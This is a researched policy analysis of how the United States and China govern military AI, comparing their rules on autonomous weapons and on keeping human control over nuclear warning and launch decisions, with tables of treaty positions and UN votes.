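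In its strategy, the Department of War (2026) says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". It does not define the term, which normally means that an AI system does not quite do what people want. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster fielding, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, this would let the board waive the weapons review in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is policy, not statute. But the strategy never mentions the directive, and the directive itself leaves such waivers to the deputy secretary.

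The strategy also calls for AI models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. These terms conflict with the position of Anthropic, which supplied its AI model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough to support. It also opposed mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including that no company should be able to block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on.

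The dispute shows that the Pentagon will not let a supplier decide whether the United States uses autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon was about to field one that used Claude. A government can object to a contractor's veto over a weapon even if its own rules still forbid that weapon, and officials said throughout that commanders remain in charge.

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use more of these systems. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target start date is 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may need an act of Congress. The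 army also has orders to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems, including artillery and missile units, by fiscal year 2028.

### The nuclear rule

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warning and advice that reach the president, where the false alarm of 1979 arose, as well as the launch order.

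A posture review states one administration's policy, which the next can change. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 gave part of the promise a firmer basis by making it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

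The framework that accompanied Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the actions that the posture review had listed. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex. The prohibition may survive there, or the administration may have dropped it as a side effect of repealing everything else.

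Congress may restore part of the 2022 promise. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the information used to make it. The draft also omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The final act may differ from the committee's draft.

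Official statements also call for human control of nuclear decisions, but they don't specify how far that control extends. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help people with nuclear decisions but never make them. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". A nuclear launch must be one of these, but the official did not define the term, so it is unclear whether classifying a radar signal is another.

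### Whether the safeguards have weakened

Trump administration officials maintain the safeguards are intact. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for how their forces use them. The same Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Just Security found no reports that the United States deploys fully autonomous weapons for attack. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing weapons review into law, require that operators have ways to intervene, and set up a record of failures and near misses. Democrats wrote most of this language, and the committee's Republicans accepted it.

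Critics see a steady loosening of the rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, takes this view of the June memorandum. The new targeting doctrine partly supports the critics' view. NDTV reports that the doctrine describes present practice as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person initiates each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The passage on autonomy is in a chapter about the future and does not authorise the use of such systems today.

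Cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office are stronger evidence of loosening, because the directive relies on that office to set testing standards and judge whether weapons meet them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though staffing has since partly recovered. The GAO warned that if the shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee whether weapons work as they should. Reviews can catch fewer faults when too few people are left to examine the tests, even if every formal requirement stays in place. On this evidence, the written safeguards for weapons have mostly held so far, but the Pentagon is less able to enforce them.

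### What a Chinese planner could infer

If an uncrewed American vessel fired on a Chinese warship, an officer in Beijing who had read all of these texts could not conclude that an American commander had approved the shot. If the vessel was built to find and attack warships on its own, its design should have passed the senior review, unless the deputy secretary had waived it. But that review approves a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, so it would not show whether Washington wanted this attack. An operator might also have selected the warship as a target, or the software might have failed.

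Most of the facts that would settle the matter are secret. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals or waivers, and governments rarely reveal their rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. The January strategy has a classified annex, and NSPM-11 is supposed to have one too. Examining the vessel might not help either, since the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or act alone, depending on how its owners run it.

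Some of the public language could make a cautious planner expect the worst. Project Grant, one of the seven projects in the January strategy, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The strategy does not explain the phrase, and a Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder whether it means provoking Chinese forces to see how they react. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. This accusation and the targeting doctrine's remark about rivals suggest that American commanders might delegate more to machines if they believed that China already had.

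The planner could be more confident about nuclear weapons. In every public statement on the subject, the United States keeps the launch decision with a person, and an administration that wanted to give that decision to a machine would have to abandon a policy that Congress has endorsed. The planner could learn much less from these texts about how much AI would shape the warning a president received, or how many minutes the president would have to question it.

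## Chinese rules and doctrine on military AI

China has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot look up which officials must approve an autonomous weapon or when it may fire. They rely instead on a military textbook, a few diplomatic papers and many articles by Chinese experts. An American officer trying to explain a shot from a Chinese vessel would therefore have far less to read than a Chinese planner trying to explain a shot from an American one. Chinese officials have said repeatedly that people must stay in control of weapons, but what that requires of a ship's crew or a missile unit is mostly secret, and Chinese leaders may not have settled it.

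### Which sources carry authority

White papers and position papers carry the most weight because they publicly commit the Chinese government, though usually in general terms. Internal orders would be more informative, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, keeps them secret. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the PLA has not released official guidance on its concepts for fighting with AI.

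*Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University, is somewhat less authoritative. It shows what officers learn about future war but does not give them orders.

Articles in newspapers and journals mostly show debate, even when the author serves in the military. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026) introduces one example, a full-page article on war and artificial general intelligence by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, which the military's newspaper printed in January 2025. Such an article shows that the PLA tolerates an idea in print, but not that any unit has permission to act on it. There are thousands of these articles, but Metcalf (2022) found only a handful of somewhat authoritative PLA sources on the ethics of military AI.

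Censorship makes the articles harder to interpret, since an objection may be missing because nobody holds it or because nobody dares to publish it. Published doubts about the PLA's abilities probably deserve more attention than published enthusiasm, because publishing them is professionally risky.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese planners describe military modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives a force engines and armour, informatization links its sensors, weapons and headquarters through digital networks, and intelligentization adds AI and other advanced technologies. Xi Jinping urged the PLA in 2017 to speed up this last stage. Under China's 14th Five-Year Plan, the PLA was to develop all three together. Bresnick describes the official definitions as purposefully vague.

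Suppose a Chinese drone spots an American destroyer. In an informatized force, the drone sends the picture over a network to a headquarters, where officers identify the ship and choose a missile. In an intelligentized force, software would identify the ship, compare the picture with radar and satellite data, and recommend an attack within seconds. An officer might still have to approve the attack, and a force could adopt most of this automation without letting any machine fire on its own.

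Military AI appeals to China partly as a chance to catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's military, has called intelligentization a rare opportunity to overtake competitors. Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick read expect AI to shorten the time between seeing a target and striking it, and some expect far fewer soldiers on future battlefields, though the number of officers approving attacks from a distance may not fall.

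Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that *Science of Military Strategy 2020* marked a decisive turn in Chinese doctrine. PLA thinking had centred on informatization since the 1990s, but the 2020 textbook treats intelligentized warfare, in which people and machines work together to decide faster than the enemy, as the main model of future conflict. "Codifying" is probably too strong a word, because the textbook describes the kind of war to prepare for, but officers would still need separate orders to know whether, for example, a drone boat may fire without approval.

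### Ethics, sovereignty and the Party

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) draws on official, military and academic writing for what it calls the first systematic mapping of Chinese discussion of the subject. It finds that Chinese authors actively debate the ethics of military AI, contrary to the idea that China simply rejects such ethics. Three principles define the discussion: each country may set its own ethical standards, human control means control led by the Communist Party, and ambiguity is useful.

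In line with the first principle, the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use AI weapons. A foreign government therefore could not fault a Chinese weapon merely for falling short of Western ethics. But the ministry also appeals to "common values of humanity", and it claims less freedom over law than over ethics, accepting that new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight.

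The principle of Party control matters more in a crisis, and it could lead to two opposite arrangements. In one, senior leaders approve important shots. Communist Party doctrine demands absolute leadership over the PLA, so leaders who take it seriously have a strong reason to make these decisions themselves, especially any that might start a war with the United States. Mayer reads *Science of Military Strategy 2020* this way. The text acknowledges a need for flexibility, but it presents AI as a way to speed up central decisions and does not encourage junior officers to act on their own. Better sensors and software would also let senior leaders follow a distant operation in detail.

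The same wish for control could lead leaders who distrust their officers to prefer a vessel that follows instructions headquarters has written in advance. An officer may hesitate, misunderstand an order or put a local judgement ahead of Beijing's, whereas a machine has no loyalties and no career to protect. Leaders would exercise control when they approved the instructions, perhaps months before the vessel met an enemy. Beijing could still describe the vessel as under the Party's control even if it fired without further approval.

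Giving vessels their instructions in advance becomes more attractive if an enemy can jam communications, because central approval fails as soon as a vessel loses contact. Chinese experts worry about maintaining communications in a major war. They also doubt that AI is reliable enough, which weakens the case for trusting a machine to follow its instructions. Public sources do not show whether the PLA has chosen central approval or advance instructions, and it may use both for different weapons. If an American officer assumed that the Party approves every important shot, the officer would mistake a shot fired under old instructions for a decision by Xi.

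Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson interpret Chinese ambiguity as a strategy for taking part in international cooperation without giving up military options. China's wording on human control fits this interpretation. In 2021 the foreign ministry said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without saying which systems were relevant. The government repeated the phrase in its arms control white paper of November 2025, a year after Xi and Joe Biden had agreed specifically on human control over nuclear weapons. Vague wording can also mean that officials disagree or have not decided, and an outsider would have trouble distinguishing either from a deliberate strategy.

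### The weapon China calls unacceptable

China has been most specific about which autonomous weapons the world should ban. In 2018 it proposed a definition with five features, according to a journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post. The 2021 position paper left out the features but called for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time. *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China submitted to United Nations talks in Geneva, called weapons with all five features unacceptable and proposed prohibiting them through a treaty modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. It allowed acceptable weapons to be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with humanitarian law.

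The proposed ban would be narrow. For example, it would not cover some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. A loitering munition with an explosive warhead would be allowed if it hunts for a single type of naval radar, its operator can recall it by radio until the final dive, and its software does not learn during the flight.

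| Feature of an unacceptable weapon | Meaning in China's 2022 paper | Does the recallable munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | People do not intervene or exercise control at any point in the task | Arguable, since it attacks alone but an operator can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
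| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

The munition lacks at least three of the five features, so the ban would not cover it. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the munition, and it arguably has three of the features. It would still fall outside the ban because it attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. But it would also fail China's test for an acceptable weapon, because people must be able to suspend such a weapon at any time. The 2022 paper does not explain how governments should treat weapons that fall between the two categories.

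Chinese diplomats confirmed the narrow reading. In *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, a campaigner's account of the Geneva talks, Acheson (2022) reports that China insisted on taking the five features together. Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons, but China did not see this as a problem.

The ban would barely restrict armed forces. Few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot stop, that kills indiscriminately and that changes its behaviour unpredictably, and existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks. Swarms of armed drones and uncrewed warships would remain legal if their owners could call them off. A weapon with no off switch would also be legal if it attacked only tanks. China also accepts any degree of autonomy in functions that do not kill, such as reconnaissance, and wants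 each country to set its own rules for acceptable weapons.

The proposal still goes further than Russia's position at the same talks that no new rules were necessary. China's condition for acceptable weapons could be strict, since "at any time", read literally, would exclude many missiles that nobody can recall after launch. But the condition comes from a diplomatic proposal, and nothing public shows that the PLA applies it. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent ban, but it binds American officials, who would normally have to review the loitering munition twice.

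Beijing could call the Chinese vessel that fires on an American destroyer an acceptable weapon if it has a working stop command, even if nobody approved the shot. American officers therefore could not infer from China's diplomatic position that a commander had ordered the shot.

### Chinese doubts and Chinese purchases

Chinese experts are less confident about AI than the PLA's slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 mostly gave no affiliation.

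Many of these authors thought the PLA lagged behind the American military. They worried about cyber security, poor military data, a lack of high-end sensors, and weak standards for testing. Many also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat. They warned that an unreliable system might attack Chinese troops or civilians, or start or escalate a war.

About 45 per cent of the articles in the sample were about barriers. The share of Chinese experts who are pessimistic may differ, since an author can describe a technical problem and still expect to solve it. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as evidence of weakness, as Chinese authors may avoid criticising the PLA directly. This is sensible for a censored literature, but it may exaggerate the doubts, because engineers also recommend improvements to good systems. The sample ends in 2022, and some of the problems may have eased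 since then.

The study still gives some reason to question claims that China will accept risks that democracies won't. Mayer argues that the PLA faces fewer ethical and legal restrictions and may therefore field immature systems earlier. The experts in Bresnick's sample give practical reasons against doing so that apply under any political system, such as the risk that a weapon will hit its own side. But these experts do not decide what the PLA deploys, and Bresnick makes no claim about their influence.

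CSET has also examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related Chinese defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. Purchases on this scale show that Chinese interest in military AI goes well beyond journal articles. However, the notices do not show whether a unit uses what it bought, let alone whether the system may act without approval, and the most sensitive contracts may never appear in public. Bresnick similarly told Lawfare that spending a lot of money on AI is not the same as making a lot of progress.

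*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, lists earlier contracts, from 2020, for drone swarm subsystems, satellite image analysis and an AI platform to warn of cyber threats. PLA researchers have also connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The PLA uses the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. These examples are closer to practice than a textbook is, but most of them concern information and planning, and they provide little evidence about permission to fire.

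### No first use and rapid launch

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. It repeated the promise in two white papers in 2025 and added that it will "unconditionally" refrain from using or threatening to use them against countries that have none. In the November paper, it also described the force it is building, which will have strategic early warning and rapid response. If China launched on a warning that turned out to be false, it would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

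Chinese nuclear command seems designed to be centralized and fast. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations, according to an American study that Saalman cites. This would keep the decision with the top leadership and leave fewer officers who might raise doubts between a warning and a launch.

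*Science of Military Strategy 2020* emphasises rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation sees the same priority in technical research. It cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese researchers worried mainly about false negatives, meaning real attacks that a system misses, and less about false alarms. American military analysts did not share this emphasis. The Chinese concern is understandable because China has a smaller arsenal and could lose much of its ability to retaliate if it missed a real attack.

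More recently, a PLA university praised an officer at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Other Chinese experts want more caution. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms will become more likely if the major powers all raise the readiness of their nuclear forces.

China has the satellites and radars to require two independent confirmations of an attack, but the Jamestown Foundation's analysts doubt that it has such a rule. Chinese researchers are working on software that would merge data from many sensors into one assessment, and some expect AI to separate real attacks from false alarms without slowing the response. Merging the data can correct an error in one sensor, but it could also make the software a single point of failure, as in the earlier example of one AI model interpreting both satellite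 and radar data.

The analysts admit they cannot judge China's practice with high confidence. Their case depends partly on how rarely Chinese journals discuss political or procedural safeguards, but a secret rule, such as one requiring two sensors, would not appear there. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists were confident that a conflict with the United States would not become nuclear. That confidence could make Chinese leaders careless about conventional or cyber attacks that Americans might see as a threat to their nuclear forces. The strategists were less confident that anyone could control nuclear escalation once it had begun, which gives Chinese leaders a strong reason not to start even a small nuclear exchange.

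In a 2018 report summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University feared that American AI would find China's mobile missile launchers, and suggested that a defender could respond by attacking or deceiving the enemy's detection devices. A Chinese planner might see this as protecting China's ability to retaliate. But if the devices were satellites that also warned of nuclear attack, interfering with them could lead to the misinterpreted warning that Acton described. Chen and Zhu recognised that such measures could themselves cause accidental escalation.

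Cunningham and Fravel did their research before most of China's recent nuclear expansion, and Chinese views may have changed as the arsenal grew. Kristensen and colleagues write that the expansion's effect on Chinese nuclear policy remains to be seen.

### AI in China's nuclear-related systems

Saalman's study is the most detailed public survey of where AI may have a role in China's nuclear forces, but its summary overstates the evidence. The summary lists the H-6N bomber among the systems into which China "has integrated" AI-related functions, while the relevant chapter says only that the bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion", for example in aids that help a crew decide quickly. The study also says that AI "would" help the DF-26 missile hit moving ships, which does not show that the missile already uses it.

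There is better evidence of AI in the sensors that support these forces. China fitted AI to its Jilin-1 observation satellite in 2022 and reported 95 per cent precision in identifying small objects. A Chinese satellite with AI has tracked an American aircraft carrier. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. China's submarine-launched missiles, by contrast, do not appear in the Chinese discussions of AI that Saalman surveyed.

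Most of these uses would help China fight a conventional war as well as a nuclear one. For example, software that helps the DF-26 find a carrier would be an obvious target for American cyber operations, and an attack on it might make Chinese leaders worry about the nuclear version of the same missile. The JARI uncrewed surface vessel has no known nuclear role, but it resembles the vessel in the destroyer example. Saalman includes it in her survey of autonomous systems but does not establish when it is allowed to fire.

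Chinese experts disagree about whether AI near nuclear forces is safe. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, worries that leaders would not understand an AI in a nuclear control system well enough to know whether to believe it in an emergency. Saalman writes that outsiders cannot tell at which stages of a Chinese nuclear decision human control would apply, because China publishes so little about its command system.

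### How far Chinese thinking differs from American

Western readers may exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American ideas, partly because much Chinese writing on military AI starts from American sources. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Saalman finds American systems prominent in papers from many Chinese military and civilian institutions. When a Chinese author predicts that swarms will overwhelm a fleet, the passage may be summarizing an American concept, which a Western analyst reading it in English translation could mistake for a Chinese plan.

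Many of the supposed contrasts also weaken when American texts are compared with Chinese ones. The "AI-first" force in Hegseth's January strategy is close to what Chinese writers mean by intelligentized warfare. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is about as vague as China's "relevant weapon systems". Auditors in Washington and engineers in China have both complained about weak testing. Mayer's contrast between American "responsible AI" and a less restrained China dates from October 2025, before the Pentagon adopted its new strategy.

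This argument has limits, because two armed forces can apply the same idea differently. The PLA would apply an American idea about swarms under Party control and without a published review process. Chinese nuclear thinking also has its own origins in a small arsenal and the promise of no first use. The two countries therefore seem most alike in their ambitions for AI in conventional warfare, and less alike in how they command their forces and how much they reveal.

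Each government also accuses the other of the same fault. In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" in response to reports that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, TRT World reported. Three months later, Trump made a similar accusation against America's competitors in NSPM-11. An officer on either side who believed their own government's accusation would expect the other side's machines to fire without permission.

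## What the two governments mean by human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most specific joint commitment the two governments have made on AI and nuclear weapons, though it is not binding. It does not define "human control" or "the decision", so its scope depends on which steps count as part of the decision.

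The sentence from Lima mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the execution of that decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, went further in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, presenting the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch.

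### The stages of a nuclear decision

The path to nuclear retaliation has roughly seven stages. Satellites and radars detect heat or movement (sensing), and a system reports that the signals look like an attack (warning). Officers judge whether the report is true and who is attacking (assessment), and staff give the leader possible responses (proposing options). The leader picks one and orders it (authorisation). Networks carry the order to the forces (transmission), and crews launch the weapons (execution). Leaders in a slow crisis may have weeks for all this, but a country that launches on warning has minutes.

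The United States, France and Britain also made the broader promise of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review in a paper for the United Nations (UN) that year. They said they would keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI, but its wording covers far more of the process than the sentence from Lima.

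| Stage | A task that AI could do | US-Chinese wording of 2024 | American, British and French wording of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out a missile's heat in satellite data | Leaves it open | Covers it if the task is critical |
| Warning | Report that the signals look like an attack | Leaves it open | Covers it |
| Assessment | Estimate the probability that the attack is real | Unclear | Covers it |
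| Proposing options | Rank the possible responses | Unclear | Covers it |
| Authorisation | Choose a response and order it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Transmission | Route the order and check that it is genuine | Leaves it open | Covers it |
| Execution | Launch the weapons | Leaves it open | Covers it |

It is unclear whether the Lima sentence covers assessment and options, because "decision" has a wide and a narrow sense. American doctrine, as Shanahan explains, divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Decision-making here includes "assessment, review, and consultation", so an American general could take the Lima sentence to cover an officer's judgement about whether an attack is real. Someone who takes "decision" to mean only the leader's order would leave that judgement out. Outsiders do not know which meaning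 Chinese officers have in mind.

The narrow wording does not show that either government plans to automate the other stages. Two presidents can agree on one short sentence at a summit far more easily than on rules for seven stages, most of them secret. The American government has also been inconsistent about broader wording. An early draft of its Political Declaration on military AI recommended human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

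### The false alarm of 1983

The Petrov case shows how much can depend on the stages before a leader decides. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko reported one American missile and then four more. The sensors had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain.

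Sensing and warning both failed, and Petrov caught the error during assessment, before the Soviet leader had to decide whether to retaliate. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the reports on as a confirmed attack, the process would still have satisfied the narrow reading of the Lima sentence, because the Soviet leader would have made that decision. But it would have broken the 2022 promise, which requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision.

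This is an argument for keeping people at the warning stage, but it depends on one officer's good judgement. Another officer on the same shift might have passed the alarm on. Software could also learn that an attack with five missiles is implausible, and it would not get tired. Shanahan worries about people who dismiss a machine's warning because they prefer their instincts. In a nuclear crisis, that could be as disastrous as trusting the machine too much.

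### In, on and out of the loop

Governments and specialists usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system gathers information and acts on it. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take the next step until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time.

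If software detects a possible missile attack and a human is in the loop, an officer must confirm the alert before it reaches the president. If a human is on the loop, the alert goes to the president after, for example, 60 seconds unless the officer cancels it, so an officer who hesitates too long has in effect approved it. If humans are out of the loop, the alert goes to the president at once.

Each label applies to one stage, so a country can have a human in the loop for authorisation but not for warning. Herbert Lin complained about this ambiguity.

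The labels also help compare rules for conventional weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for some defensive weapons supervised by a human on the loop. China's test for an acceptable autonomous weapon is whether people can suspend it at any time, which also requires only a human on the loop.

### Why approval may not amount to control

A leader can approve a launch yet have little control over it if a machine supplied all the leader's information. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports several ways this could happen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts for the study, and some of them feared "good decisions based on bad information".

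One expert described a leader who must choose among ready-made responses within minutes. The leader may not know the plans well enough to change them, so whoever wrote those options has already narrowed the decision. Another expert worried about briefings from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model can produce a detailed, polished one instantly, and a president may assume that experienced staff have checked every line. An enemy could also mislead the president with a faked recording of someone the president trusts.

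Shanahan is concerned about AI in systems outside the nuclear forces. A computer-vision model might label objects in satellite images for an ordinary intelligence report, which analysts then use in an assessment that reaches the president. The president may not know that AI was involved, and asking whether the nuclear command system uses AI would not reveal it. Shanahan warns that in a crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the advice. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

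To judge whether an alarm is real, a leader needs to know how often the warning system gives false alarms and how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose the system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, then in a million days the system would report about ten false attacks and one real one. Even with so few errors, about ten of every 11 alarms would be false.

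Now suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 10,000, because the countries are close to war. Over a million days there would be about 100 real attacks and still about ten false alarms, so about ten in 11 alarms would be real. The machine is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference comes from a political judgement about what the rival is likely to do. Petrov made that judgement when he doubted that Americans would attack with five missiles. A leader who has no time to make it, or who leaves it to the software, does little more than confirm the machine's conclusion.

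The interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Shaw and colleagues describe a range of opinions, not a consensus, and most of the examples concern an American president. But the reasoning applies equally to a Chinese leader who receives a single assessment merged from many sensors, which some Chinese researchers hope to provide.

### Votes on nuclear command

Most countries have endorsed a broader idea of human control than the one Biden and Xi agreed on. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a legally non-binding text proposed by Mexico. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. This covers sensing and warning as well as the launch decision. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which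 such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

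A country could vote against the resolution and still support human control. France and Britain both voted no, even though the preamble notes with approval their promise to keep people involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions. The preamble attributes that promise only to them, although the United States had made it too.

The United States, France and Britain said they could not support the text because it left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The preamble does mention benefits, but for verifying disarmament rather than for NC3. China voted differently from the United States, by abstaining, but gave similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first.

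Some supporters were also dissatisfied. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the disarmament committee's debate, Switzerland complained that the resolution did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that nuclear-armed states still refused to support the resolution after Mexico weakened it to win them over. The Swiss objection is sound, because "human control and oversight" over a whole command system could mean that a person approves every alert or only checks the software once a year.

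### The wider record on military AI

The United States and China differ more openly over military AI in general. In 2024 the First Committee backed a resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with the United States in favour (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A year later the Assembly passed a similar resolution by 167 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing it. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in either year, so it very probably voted in favour both times.

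In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said it had changed its vote because the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and because it feared that the resolution could lead to central control over a critical technology and over American troops. It called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, citing its early rules on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. It welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries.

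The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange talks in Geneva. The American objection makes more sense as a concern about where those talks might lead, and the dispute is weak evidence of whether the United States thinks its officers should approve a shot.

Outside the UN, governments have met at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a non-binding text. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

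| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on military AI, 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | For | Apparently for |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Apparently for |
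| UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 countries | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

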